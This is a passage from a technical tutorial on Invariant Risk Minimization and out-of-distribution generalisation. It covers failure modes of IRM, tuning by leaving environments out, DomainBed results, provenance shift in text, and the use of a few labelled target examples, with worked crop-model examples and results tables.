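In this example, the sum of the unstable features alone is more accurate than the stable feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever there are too few environments and the unstable features are informative enough. In their small simulations, such predictors kept their advantage until the number of environments reached roughly the number of unstable dimensions minus the number of stable ones.

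Their count of one more environment than unstable inputs is not a general rule. It does not carry over to the crop model, which has two training climates and one unstable input, because yield is continuous there and the variance of moisture, the stable input, changes between climates. The count is also hard to apply to photographs, because nobody knows how many unstable features they contain.

### Solutions that look invariant only near the training data

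If the learner's inputs are a non-linear function of the features, even a large number of environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features when the unstable ones take values typical of some training environment, and otherwise uses all the features, as pooled training would. With photographs, such a predictor would judge an animal by its shape when the scenery is familiar and by the background when it is unfamiliar.

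When there are many unstable dimensions, very few training examples fall in the "everywhere else" region, so the penalty is tiny. In one setting of the theorem with 100 unstable dimensions, the predictor differs from the ideal one on at most about four training examples in a million. Its training error can also be slightly lower than the ideal predictor's, because it uses more information on those few examples. But if the unstable features in a new environment are far from their training values, almost every new example falls in the "everywhere else" region. If the unstable relation is also reversed strongly enough, the predictor's error rate in the new environment exceeds about 97%.

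This theorem shows that a bad solution with a nearly perfect score exists, but not that gradient training would find it. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note that the construction also relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. They look for failures in a much simpler setting, where the environments overlap completely.

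### Where IRMv1 accepts more than IRM

Their examples have a label and two inputs, again called shape and colour, which each take the value +1 or −1. With the Colored MNIST rates (shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, and colour agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other), exact IRM and its linear form both select the rule based on shape. IRMv1 approximates the linear form, in which the final rule can only multiply the representation's output by a number.

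The two differ when shape agrees with the label 90% of the time and colour agrees with it 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in another. The table gives half the mean squared error of each predictor with unlimited data.

| Colour agrees with label | Pooled training | Exact IRM | Linear IRM | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 75% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
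| 10% (new) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

All three learned predictors get the sign of the label right equally often, because the sign of their predictions matches shape even when colour disagrees. They differ in confidence. Exact IRM predicts 0.8 or −0.8 depending on shape alone. Linear IRM's predictions have magnitude 0.956 when colour agrees with shape and 0.294 when it doesn't, so linear IRM depends on colour even more than pooled training does.

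This happens because opposite errors cancel when the penalty averages over an environment. In the first training environment, the correct sizes would be 0.946 when shape and colour agree and 0.385 when they disagree, but linear IRM's predictions are slightly too large in one group and too small in the other. Exact IRM would reject this predictor because the best value to predict when shape and colour disagree is 0.385 in one environment and 0.500 in the other. The calibration check proposed by Wald and colleagues would also detect the problem.

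Adding environments doesn't fix this failure. The cancellation is exact however often colour agrees with the label, so the penalty is zero in every environment of this kind. Kamath and colleagues show that linear IRM keeps choosing the same predictor no matter how many environments are added in which colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time. It would choose the shape rule only if the average agreement across the training environments were between about 29% and 71%, because the shape rule would then have the lowest training error.

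They also trained neural networks on images with these rates. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test error than pooled training. On the version with the new rates, the theory predicts that IRMv1 should do worse than pooled training, but the two performed about the same. IRMv1 failed more visibly when they used a network that processed shape and colour separately, which is closer to the theoretical setting.

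### When the best invariant predictor changes

Exact IRM can also select the wrong predictor when several are truly invariant. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, each of two inputs is −1, 0 or 1. In every environment, the average label given either input alone is 0.3 times that input, so the rules "0.3 times the first input" and "0.3 times the second input" are both invariant. The relation between the label and the two inputs together changes across environments, so IRM has to select one of the two rules.

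An input is uninformative when it equals 0. The first input is 0 a third of the time in every environment, so its error, measured as half the mean squared error, is always 0.470. The second input is 0 more often in some environments than in others. If it is 0 only 13% of the time in training, its error is 0.461 and IRM selects it. If it is then 0 93% of the time in a new environment, its error rises to 0.497, barely better than always predicting 0. IRM thus identifies every invariance correctly but still selects the input with the higher worst-case risk. Requiring the joint distribution of predictions and labels to stay the same would lead it to select the first input, but in the crop model this requirement would rule out moisture, whose variance changes.

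For inputs and labels with finitely many values, Kamath and colleagues partly establish when invariance in training carries over to new environments. Suppose a few numbers, such as the share of images with misleading colours, describe each environment. If the probabilities of inputs and labels vary continuously with these numbers, even infinitely many training environments may not guarantee invariance in new ones, because the pattern can change outside the range they cover. If the probabilities are analytic functions of these numbers, such as polynomials, their behaviour over a small range determines them everywhere. Almost any two environments are then enough for exact IRM. For linear IRM, the proof requires a continuous range of environments.

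### Noisy data and difficult optimisation

These results assume unlimited data. With a finite sample, no useful predictor is likely to meet the conditions exactly. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which linear IRM finds the shape rule, then changed the rates by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error. After that, only the predictor that always outputs 0 satisfied all the conditions. In the crop model, small errors in the estimates for A, B and D would move the three ellipses so that they no longer met at the causal rule. A finite penalty allows small violations of the conditions, but strengthening it without adding data pushes the learner towards always predicting 0.

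A strong penalty also makes training harder. Suppose a learner in climate A uses only moisture and adjusts its weight w. The IRMv1 objective is

(1 − w)² + 1 + 4λ·(w² − w)².

The objective is lowest at w = 1, where it equals 1.00. But with λ = 100 and a start at w = 0, training in small steps stops at w = 0.0025. The objective is about 2.0 there and rises to about 26 near w = 0.5 before falling again. This barrier does not exist when λ is below 2, so an analyst could start with a weak penalty and strengthen it once w is close to 1.

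Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, avoid the two-level problem by dividing the work into separate steps. Their method, iCaRL, works as follows:

1. Train a variational autoencoder, a network that explains the inputs through a smaller number of hidden variables. The distribution of these variables may depend on the target and the environment.
2. Test the recovered variables in pairs to find the causes of the target. If two variables both cause the target, knowing the target makes them more dependent on each other.
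3. Train an ordinary predictor on those causes. In a new environment, estimate the hidden variables from the inputs before predicting.

Lu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this gives the best possible out-of-distribution predictor even for non-linear relations. The proof adds demanding assumptions. There must be no unrecorded common cause, the hidden variables must produce the inputs in the same way everywhere, and their distribution must belong to a certain broad family. The data must also contain at least 2n + 1 distinct combinations of target value and environment for n hidden variables. With ten hidden variables and two classes, that means at least eleven environments. A continuous target takes many values, so far fewer environments could be enough.

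In their first simulation, the target was equal to one hidden variable, and a second hidden variable was a noisy copy of the target. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 and 2 in the two training environments and 100 in the test environment. When the inputs were a non-linear function of these variables, the test error was 220.79 for pooled training, 149.60 for IRM and 28.16 for iCaRL. iCaRL's error was much lower than the other two, but always predicting the target's average would have given an error of about 1.00, because the target had a variance of 1. When the inputs were a linear function, pooled training and IRM had errors of 0.00, while iCaRL had an error of 1.01, no better than predicting the average.

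### Overfitting that removes the penalty

A large network can make the penalty disappear by memorising its training data. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves that if the total training error is at most δ, the penalty in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L measures how fast the derivative in the penalty can change. For squared error and predictions with an average square of 1, L is 2. A training error of 0.001 then limits the penalty to 0.004, whichever features the network uses. Adding environments doesn't prevent this if the network can memorise them too.

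In the last 50 rounds of training on Colored MNIST, the IRMv1 penalty was almost zero, but test accuracy was lower than with two modified versions of IRMv1 whose penalties remained higher.

Both of Yoshida and Slavakis's versions replace IRMv1's penalty, which averages the derivative over an environment and then squares it, with one that squares the derivative for each example and then averages. This change lets them extrapolate, because a weighted sum of the new penalties equals the penalty for a mixture of the environments, and negative weights represent environments beyond the observed ones. For example, if the penalties are 0.1 and 0.3, and the weights must sum to 1 with none below −1, the largest weighted sum is 0.5, from weights of −1 and 2. One version uses this worst case, while the other adds up the penalties and also penalises their variance. Both assume that new environments differ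 from the training ones in the same ways that the training ones differ from each other, but to a greater degree.

The table gives test accuracy. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and VLCS combines four photograph collections. The average also includes a fourth dataset, a coloured version of FashionMNIST.

| Method | Colored MNIST | PACS | VLCS | Average of four |
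|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 30.9% | 76.7% | 57.7% | 48.4% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 75.5% | 58.4% | 68.2% |
| Variance version | 68.1% | 75.9% | 58.4% | 69.3% |
| Worst-case version | 66.8% | 72.7% | 59.0% | 68.0% |

The variance version improved on IRMv1 by 3.4 points on Colored MNIST and 1.1 points on average. On PACS, pooled training still did best.

The worst-case version did better on simulated data similar to the crop model, with five stable and five unstable inputs. As the two training environments became more alike, IRMv1's learned weights moved further from the correct ones. The worst-case version reduced the error in the stable inputs' weights by 55%, 72% and 29% in three settings, but the error was still large in the setting with the most similar environments.

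The new penalty is not zero for a stable rule, because single examples have noisy derivatives even when the average derivative is zero. In the crop model with normally distributed variables, the causal rule has a penalty of 4.0 in climate A and 16.0 in climate B. The faulty rule with weights −0.44 and 0.62 has lower penalties, 3.8 and 10.7, and lower training error. Training with either version of the penalty would therefore not select the causal rule over the faulty one. The new penalty addresses overfitting, but an analyst with too few environments would still need more of them.

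### Stable features that already determine the label

In the crop model, using greenness improves the prediction because it adds information about yield that moisture lacks. In many image tasks, the stable features already contain all the available information about the label. Once we know an animal's shape, for example, seeing the pasture doesn't help us decide whether it is a cow. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that IRM can fail even in this case, however many environments it has.

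Take a stable input that is 0 or 1 and always equals the label, and an unstable input that usually equals it. Consider the classifier that predicts 1 when

stable input + 0.5·(unstable input) ≥ 0.75.

The classifier makes no mistakes in training, because the sum is at most 0.5 when the stable input is 0 and at least 1 when it is 1. No other final rule can do better in any environment, so the classifier meets the IRM condition even with infinitely many environments. It still works if the unstable input becomes misleading, as long as that input stays between 0 and 1. But if the unstable input reaches 3 while the stable input is 0, the sum is 1.5 and the classifier wrongly predicts 1.

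In linear classification, the stable features must also stay within their training range. If they leave a gap between the two classes, many boundaries separate the training data equally well, and no algorithm can determine which one is right for new cases in the gap or beyond. Ahuja and colleagues prove that no guarantee is possible when the features leave their training range. Linear regression avoids this problem because the training data determine the slope of the line, and so its values outside that range.

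Ahuja and colleagues fix this with the information bottleneck, the principle of keeping as little information about the inputs as accurate prediction allows. In the example, each input alone carries 1 bit. If they agree 90% of the time, the pair carries 1.47 bits. The stable input alone is the smallest representation that makes no errors, so the method selects it. In practice, they add the variance of the model's output to the IRMv1 objective, as a rough substitute for the amount of information.

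The bottleneck cannot replace the invariance penalty. If two stable inputs are both needed to predict a noisy label, and one unstable input predicts it more accurately, then a predictor that uses only the unstable input is both smaller and more accurate, so the bottleneck alone would select it. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the two penalties and prove that the combination finds the right predictor whether or not the stable features determine the label. When the stable features do determine the label, the proof also assumes that they stay within their training range and leave a gap between the classes, and that each unstable feature is a linear function of the stable ones plus bounded noise.

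On a simulated task of this kind, with cows, camels and backgrounds in mind, they compared the error rates of four methods.

| Training environments | Pooled training | IRM | Bottleneck alone | Bottleneck with IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

The bottleneck removed the error with three environments. With six, it worked only without the IRM penalty, so combining the two, as the theory recommends, lost almost all its advantage. On a regression task in which the stable features did not determine the target, the combination had an error of 11.68 with three environments, which was higher than IRM's 11.15 but lower than the 13.36 from pooled training. An analyst who knows that people labelled the images based on the object itself has good reason to try the bottleneck alone.

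### Choosing the wrong kind of invariance

IRM also fails when its condition is wrong for the data. In the symptom example in the previous section, IRM rejected a reliable symptom because the disease became rarer, while matching distributions within each class would have kept it. Adding more hospitals would not fix this, because any further differences in how common the disease is would also violate IRM's condition.

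Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, propose a method, SaCRL, that chooses the condition from the data. It considers three:

- The representation has the same distribution in every environment among cases with the same target.
- The target has the same distribution in every environment among cases with the same representation, as IRM roughly requires.
- The representation has the same distribution in every environment.

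During training, the method measures how much the representation violates each condition and puts most weight on the one with the smallest violation. Behnam and Wang argue that only the right condition is compatible with accurate prediction. Their argument assumes that one of three causal structures produced the data, and that the environments vary in enough ways to distinguish these structures. In simulations that met these assumptions, the method identified the correct structure in at least 95% of runs with 5,000 examples. On PACS, statistical tests rejected all three conditions for every choice of training environments, so the selected structure was at best the closest of the three.

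On a version of Colored MNIST, SaCRL reached 45.2% test accuracy, compared with 27.2% for pooled training and 21.3% for IRM. The gain is clear, but guessing would give 50%, and Behnam and Wang chose the penalty strength using the test environment. The dataset is also a poor test of selection, because digit shape meets all three conditions. Colour meets the third, since about half the digits are red and half green in every environment. A method that is allowed to meet only the least violated condition can therefore rely on colour without a penalty, which might be one reason accuracy stayed below 50%.

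With a fixed pretrained network, SaCRL beat pooled training by 2.1 points on PACS, 4.4 on VLCS and 3.1 on OfficeHome, a set of images of everyday objects. When Behnam and Wang trained the whole network and tested on the photographs in PACS, SaCRL reached 95.0%, pooled training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. They suggest the pretrained network already handled photographs so well that the choice of method hardly mattered.

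## Tuning the method and judging whether it worked

Penalty methods such as IRM have a weight, λ or γ, that sets how much accuracy they give up for stability. A poorly chosen weight can be worse than no penalty. With FAIR, a moderate weight made the predictor worse in climate C, and only a strong one improved it. Analysts usually choose such a weight by holding back some data and keeping the value with the lowest error on it, but here the result depends on which data they hold back.

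### Why the two obvious test sets fail

Suppose the analyst holds back a random tenth of the training data to choose λ. These examples come from the same mixture of environments as the rest, and pooled training minimises average error on that mixture. In climates A and B, the pooled rule has an error of 0.42, compared with 1.00 for the causal rule, "yield equals moisture". The analyst would therefore choose λ = 0. With little data, a positive λ might give a lower held-out error by reducing overfitting, but that would not show that the chosen rule is more stable.

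Choosing λ by the predictor's error in the test environment uses data that an analyst would not have in practice. One of the false solutions to the IRM problem in climates A and B has weights of 0.42 on moisture and −0.15 on greenness. Its average error in those climates is 3.36, but its error in C is 0.93, slightly below the causal rule's 1.00. An analyst who tuned on C could choose this rule and report an accuracy that nobody could have obtained without yields from C. Behnam and Wang tuned their penalty this way on Colored MNIST, so their result shows how well the method can perform with a well-chosen penalty, but not whether an analyst could have found that penalty without test data.

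*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) argues that a method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings. Any rule for choosing them assumes something about how the new environment resembles the old ones. The paper recommends that researchers label results from methods tuned on the test environment and limit how often they consult that environment.

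Earlier work offers two other rules. One tunes the method on a different dataset, which helps only if the two datasets change in similar ways. The other keeps the hyperparameter setting with the lowest training objective, including the penalty. That rule cannot choose λ, because lowering λ reduces the objective of any predictor with a nonzero penalty, even if its predictions stay the same.

### Leaving out one environment at a time

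Holding out a whole training environment imitates the real task better. For each candidate λ, the analyst trains on all the environments but one, measures the error in the one left out, and repeats this until each environment has been left out once. The analyst then picks the λ with the lowest average error and retrains on all the environments.

The table applies this to the crop model, assuming unlimited data. It compares least squares on both inputs with least squares on moisture alone. Climate D is the third climate from the previous section, where the effect of yield on greenness is 0.5.

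| Training climates | Climate left out | Error with both inputs | Error with moisture alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| B | A | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| **Average, two climates** | | **0.97** | **1.00** |
| B and D | A | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| A and D | B | 1.44 | 1.00 |
| A and B | D | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| **Average, three climates** | | **1.04** | **1.00** |

Keeping greenness gives a slightly lower average held-out error with two climates, but a slightly higher one with three. The difference in worst held-out error is clearer in both cases, at 1.25 or 1.44 with greenness and 1.00 without it, so an analyst who cares about the worst case should compare it as well as the average.

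The procedure can detect a relation that changes among the training environments, but not one that changes only later. When fitted to all three training climates, least squares on both inputs has an error of 2.64 in climate C, far above the 1.04 estimated from the held-out climates, because greenness rises with yield in A, B and D but falls with it in C. The held-out error therefore estimates performance in new climates that resemble the training ones, but it is a poor estimate for climates where a relation reverses.

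Two training environments are also too few to tune IRM this way. Holding one out leaves only one for training, and the least-squares rule already has zero penalty there. Every λ therefore gives the same rule and the same held-out error.

When two environments are nearly copies of each other, such as hospitals that share patients or farms on neighbouring fields with the same soil, leaving out only one of them is a weak test of whether a predictor holds in new settings. It is better to leave out related environments together, although this reduces the number of separate tests.

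### A procedure for tuning and checking

An analyst with at least three environments could proceed as follows:

1. Train the simple baselines. These are a constant prediction, pooled training, pooled training on data rebalanced across environments and classes, and a model with only the inputs that subject knowledge suggests are stable. Give each trained model the same network, data augmentation and number of tuning trials as the penalty method.
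2. Run the penalty method with λ = 0 and check that it matches pooled training. Then raise λ tenfold at a time until the predictions become nearly constant.
3. For each λ, leave out each environment in turn. Record the error there and plot actual outcomes against predictions, with a separate curve for each environment.
4. Choose λ by a rule fixed in advance, such as the lowest worst-case error among the held-out environments.
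5. Repeat the whole search with new random seeds and data splits, including the choice of λ.
6. Use the test environment once, after all the choices are final.

A method may look better because its random search happened to try a good setting. Repeating only the last training run would not reveal this, which is why step 5 matters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times for this reason.

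The plots in step 3 show whether the penalty helped. The next table gives four possible outcomes after training on climates A and B, with D left out. The slope comes from regressing actual yield on predicted yield, and it is 1 when predictions have the right scale.

| Outcome | Weights on moisture and greenness | Average error in A and B | Slope in A, B | Slope in D | Error in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
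| Penalty inactive | 0.31, 0.38 | 0.42 | 1.39, 0.94 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Stable rule | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| False solution | −0.44, 0.62 | 0.91 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.35 | 2.15 |
| Model collapsed | 0, 0 | 3.50 | Undefined | Undefined | 2.00 |

If the penalty is inactive, the errors and slopes stay close to those of pooled training, even as λ rises. λ may still be too small, or a large network may have memorised the training data, which makes the penalty vanish. If the model has collapsed, its error is nearly the same as the constant baseline's and its predictions barely vary. Strengthening the penalty gradually may prevent this collapse. The false solution looks perfect when judged by the training slopes, and only testing on the climate left out can expose it.

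A score for invariance alone would not detect a collapsed representation. *CRIC* (Tang and Liu, 2024) proposes a score that reweights the predictions from one environment to match the inputs of another, then compares their average with the average prediction in that second environment. The squared differences are divided by those for an ordinary model, so the ordinary model scores 1 and a perfectly invariant representation scores 0. Tang and Liu point out that a representation that outputs 0 for every example also scores 0, so they advise balancing the score against predictive performance. The score also compares only averages. If the variables in the crop model are normally distributed, every average is 0, so the score becomes 0/0 and cannot reveal a problem with greenness.

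High error in a new environment can have causes other than an unstable relation. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) distinguishes four sources of error: underfitting in training, classes that the representation does not separate in the test environment, misalignment between training and test data, and a classifier that is not invariant. If the model already does badly in training, the analyst should fix that first, because strengthening the penalty will probably make it worse.

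### DomainBed and the return of pooled training

For several years, researchers tested new methods with different datasets, networks and tuning rules, so nobody could tell which differences came from the methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common test for fourteen methods on seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST, PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and the camera-trap images from Beery and colleagues. In every test they hid one environment and trained on the others. They ran 20 random trials of each method's settings and trained 58,000 models in all.

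The experiments used three rules for choosing hyperparameters: accuracy on held-back data from the training environments, accuracy on a training environment left out of fitting, and accuracy in the test environment. The table gives average test accuracy over the seven datasets, then accuracy on Colored MNIST alone.

| Rule for choosing settings | Pooled, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Pooled, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
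|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-like data | 66.6% | 65.4% | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Leave one environment out | 63.2% | 62.0% | 36.7% | 40.3% |
| Test environment | 68.7% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 67.7% |

Carefully tuned pooled training matched or beat most of the specialised methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that no method improved on pooled training's average by more than one point under any of the rules, but in their own figures CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across environments, was 1.8 points ahead when they left out one environment. They found no statistically significant improvement over pooled training, but a modest gain would have been hard to detect with three repetitions.

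IRM's lower average comes mostly from DomainNet, a large collection of pictures in different styles. IRM scored 33.9% on it and pooled training scored 40.9%, which accounts for 1.0 of the 1.2 points between their averages in the first row. IRM's standing against pooled training also changed between versions of the study. When both methods used the test environment for tuning, IRM was ahead by 69.2% to 68.9% in the first version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), but 1.8 points behind in the published version.

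The Colored MNIST columns show how much the tuning rule matters. Each score averages three tests, each with a different environment hidden, so it can't be compared with the 66.9% that IRM reached in its original demonstration. When the hidden environment is the one with reversed colours, a colour rule scores 10%. When it is one of the other two, the training data includes the reversed environment, so colour is no longer useful on average, and a shape rule can reach 75%. The average of 10%, 75% and 75% is 53%, close to what every method but one scored when tuned on training-like data. IRM's 9.9-point advantage appeared only when the settings were tuned on the test environment.

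Choosing settings by leaving one environment out did even worse. If the hidden environment has 90% colour agreement, the other two have 80% and 10%. A network trained on either of these learns a colour rule that fails badly on the other, while a network that has learned nothing scores 50% there. Leaving one out therefore favours settings that learn nothing. Pooled training's 36.7% is the average of 50%, 50% and 10%, as one would expect if such settings were chosen in two of the three tests.

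Pooled training was so competitive partly because it used a better network. Replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised its average over the seven datasets by 3.7 points, more than any specialised method added. Many of the other methods also become nearly the same as pooled training when their penalty is set close to zero, so tuning them on training-like data may have turned them into the baseline. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that their negative result applies to their own setting. They question, for example, whether a network trained on photographs should be expected to recognise cartoons, when collecting a few labelled cartoons would be easier.

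### Later comparisons with IRM

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, compared IRM with pooled training while testing their own method. They used Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and two tasks from Spawrious, a set of synthetic dog-breed pictures whose backgrounds change between training and test.

| Task | Pooled, average | IRM, average | Pooled, worst group | IRM, worst group |
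|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 33.0% | 65.1% | 25.1% | 64.6% |
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 89.2% | 23.7% | 84.4% |
| Spawrious, easier task | 91.0% | 93.0% | 84.1% | 86.2% |
| Spawrious, harder task | 77.4% | 64.7% | 54.9% | 35.2% |

The large gains on the first two tasks are hard to attribute to the penalty, because IRM's training also drew equal numbers of examples from each environment, while pooled training drew at random. On Waterbirds, the other four methods with equal sampling had a worst-group accuracy within about one point of IRM's, although their penalties differ. Pooled training's worst-group accuracy there also varied by ±21.1 points. Running pooled training with equal sampling would have separated the effect of the penalty from that of the sampling.

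On the harder Spawrious task, IRM's worst-group accuracy was almost 20 points below that of pooled training. Sampling cannot explain this gap, because MMD, CORAL and DANN, which match features across environments, used the same sampling and stayed within about one point of pooled training on both average and worst-group accuracy. Results on the easier task gave no sign of the gap.

### Provenance shift in text

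Text classifiers often learn from several sources that differ in how common the target is. Suppose one hospital collected notes because they mentioned drug abuse, while another supplied ordinary notes. A classifier can learn to recognise the first hospital's abbreviations and predict drug abuse from them. If that hospital later sends ordinary notes, the shortcut fails. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) call this change provenance shift, and their *DeconDTN-Toolkit* creates it in controlled amounts.

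In their main experiment, half of all examples were positive, with about 20% positive in one source and 80% in the other. They reversed these shares in the test data. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, and trained with it five times. The table shows worst-group accuracy after the reversal.

| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Mortality from clinical notes | Hate speech | Average |
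|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| IRM | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
| GroupDRO | 84% | 36% | 50% | 57% |
| Repeating rare combinations | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Discarding common combinations | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

The last two methods remove the link between source and target before training. If two sources each have 100 notes, with 20 positive in one and 80 in the other, discarding leaves 20 positive and 20 negative notes from each. Although this removes 120 of the 200 notes, discarding had the highest average of the eighteen methods that Tan and colleagues compared.

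IRM's gain of two points is within the variation between runs. Its condition is also a poor fit for this problem, because the target is four times as common in one source as in the other. As in the earlier symptom example, IRM would reject even a genuine sign of the target. But this mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because a method that matches features separately within each class averaged only 56%.

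Tan and colleagues also tested whether better tuning could fix pooled training. They measured accuracy on the reversed data throughout training, and it never came close to accuracy on data like the training set. Even using the test data to choose when to stop would not have fixed the model. Across repeated runs, accuracy on training-like data was also a poor predictor of accuracy after the reversal.

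They recommend a stress test instead. The analyst resamples labelled data to create test sets with a weaker, absent or reversed link between source and target, then plots accuracy against the size of the change. In their three main datasets, a straight line explained 86% to 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy. Some regularity is expected, since resampling changes how many typical and exceptional cases a test set contains. For example, a classifier that is right on 90% of typical cases and 40% of exceptional ones is 80% accurate when typical cases make up 80% of the data, and 50% accurate when they make up 20%.

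The results cover only two sources and two classes, with one direction of reversal. Rebalancing also needs enough examples of every combination of source and class, so with hundreds of rare sources, the rarest combination would limit how much data the analyst could keep.

### Do causal inputs help on real data?

The tests so far used images and text, where a method must learn the stable features from the data. Tables of named inputs allow a more direct test, because researchers can choose the causal inputs by hand. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. They trained some models on only the inputs they judged to influence the target and others on all the inputs, then tested both in a new domain.

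Nastl and Hardt found that models trained on all the inputs were more accurate than models trained only on the causal ones. This was true in every task, both in the training domains and in the new one. Accuracy also fell at least as much between domains when models used only the causal inputs. Causal learning methods designed for new domains did no better than standard models trained on the same causal inputs. Nobody knows the true causes in such data, but the finding held when Nastl and Hardt changed which inputs they counted as causal.

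This is consistent with the theory, because causal inputs protect against the worst case and a particular new domain is rarely the worst case. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why pooled training often does better on realistic benchmarks. The available environments may not be enough to identify which inputs are stable, and the stable inputs may predict the target only weakly.

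Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, reply that many benchmarks cannot show the benefit of avoiding unstable relations. On these benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the new one. If relying on a shortcut reduced accuracy in the new environment, models that used the shortcut more would be more accurate in training but less accurate in the new environment. A strong positive correlation between the two accuracies is therefore a sign that the benchmark does not test for reliance on unstable relations.

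Colored MNIST passes this criterion when the reversed environment is the test. In the original experiment, IRM had lower training accuracy than pooled training but much higher test accuracy. The three main provenance datasets also lack a strong positive relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy in new settings, although Tan and colleagues measured it across only five runs of one method. The photographic datasets in DomainBed seem likely to fail the criterion, although a proper check would compare many models on each. The larger network improved test accuracy on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, DomainNet and the camera-trap images, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the main reason was better accuracy on familiar data.

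The crop model shows why both sides can be right. A benchmark that includes only climates where the pooled rule beats moisture alone would always favour pooled training and contain no information about climate C. But a grower who will face only those climates should use the pooled rule.

Choosing only benchmarks where shortcuts fail would bias the comparison the other way by excluding cases where pooled training works. The criterion identifies datasets that can test whether a method avoids shortcuts, but it doesn't show how often shortcuts reverse in practice. An analyst deciding whether to use IRM needs to know both. Nastl and Hardt's tasks are better evidence of how often shortcuts reverse, at least for tables of social and health data.

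### What a few labelled target examples add

The choice is easier when the analyst has some examples with known targets from the new environment. Suppose the analyst measures yields in a few fields in climate C and compares the pooled rule with moisture alone. If the variables are normally distributed, the comparison picks the wrong rule about 4% of the time with five fields and about 0.6% with ten. These rates are low because the two rules' errors, 3.22 and 1.00, are far apart.

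Kostin and colleagues turn this observation into a general theory for linear regression. The analyst has plenty of data from the training environments, n labelled examples from the target environment, and M candidate predictors, each trained on a different set of inputs. The margin Δ is the difference in target error between the best candidate and the next best. With enough training data, and a best candidate whose error is close enough to the lowest possible, the number of target examples needed to benefit fully from the candidates is of order

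n ≈ log(M)/Δ,

as long as n also exceeds a minimum that grows with the number of inputs. They prove that the dependence on Δ is unavoidable. With two candidates and far fewer than 1/Δ target examples, no method can reliably avoid an extra error of order Δ, even with unlimited training data.

The example has two causes of the target, X1 and X2, and two effects, X3 and X4. Every noise term has variance 1. In the new environment, the means of X1, X2 and the noise in X3 all shift by t, while the mechanism that generates X4 stays the same.

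| Inputs | Target error | At t = 1 | At t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both causes and the stable effect X4 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

Using all the inputs is best for small shifts, and dropping X3 is best once t exceeds about 1.22. The two candidates differ by 0.83 at t = 3 but only 0.06 at t = 1, so a wrong choice matters much less at t = 1, although telling them apart there takes about 15 times as many target examples. Knowing which relations are stable is therefore most valuable under large shifts, when choosing between the candidates also takes the fewest target examples.

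The example also shows why the analyst should keep several candidates. Suppose only X1 shifts between the two training environments. Every set that contains X1 passes the stability test, so ICP reports X1 alone. X1 is a cause, but a rule that uses only X1 fails when X2 shifts in the new environment. IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO keep all four inputs and fail when X3 shifts. The best stable set is among those that passed, and a few target examples can help identify it.

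Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target examples has a weaker guarantee, with an extra error of order √(log(M)/n) instead of log(M)/n. With 16 candidates and 100 examples, these quantities are 0.17 and 0.03, leaving out constants. Kostin and colleagues get the better rate with a procedure in two stages:

1. Fit a model to half of the target examples, and discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from that model's. If none is left, use the model itself.
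2. On the other half, combine the remaining candidates into one predictor, discard those too far from the combination, and repeat until the set stops changing.

The first stage protects against the case where every candidate does worse than a model trained on the target examples alone. With d inputs, the procedure's error exceeds that of the best linear rule by at most order d/n, the usual rate for a regression on n examples. The theory assumes linear models and bounded variables, and its constants are too loose to give an exact sample size. An analyst can still use its main idea by comparing the candidates' errors on the target and collecting more examples only if the difference between them would matter.

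### Choosing an approach

The table gives starting points for an analyst whose training data have environment labels. In a new environment, target data matter more than the number of training environments.

| Where the predictor will be used | Data from there | Training environments | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known environment, relation unchanged | Many labelled examples | Any number | Fit that environment separately, and test on its own held-back data |
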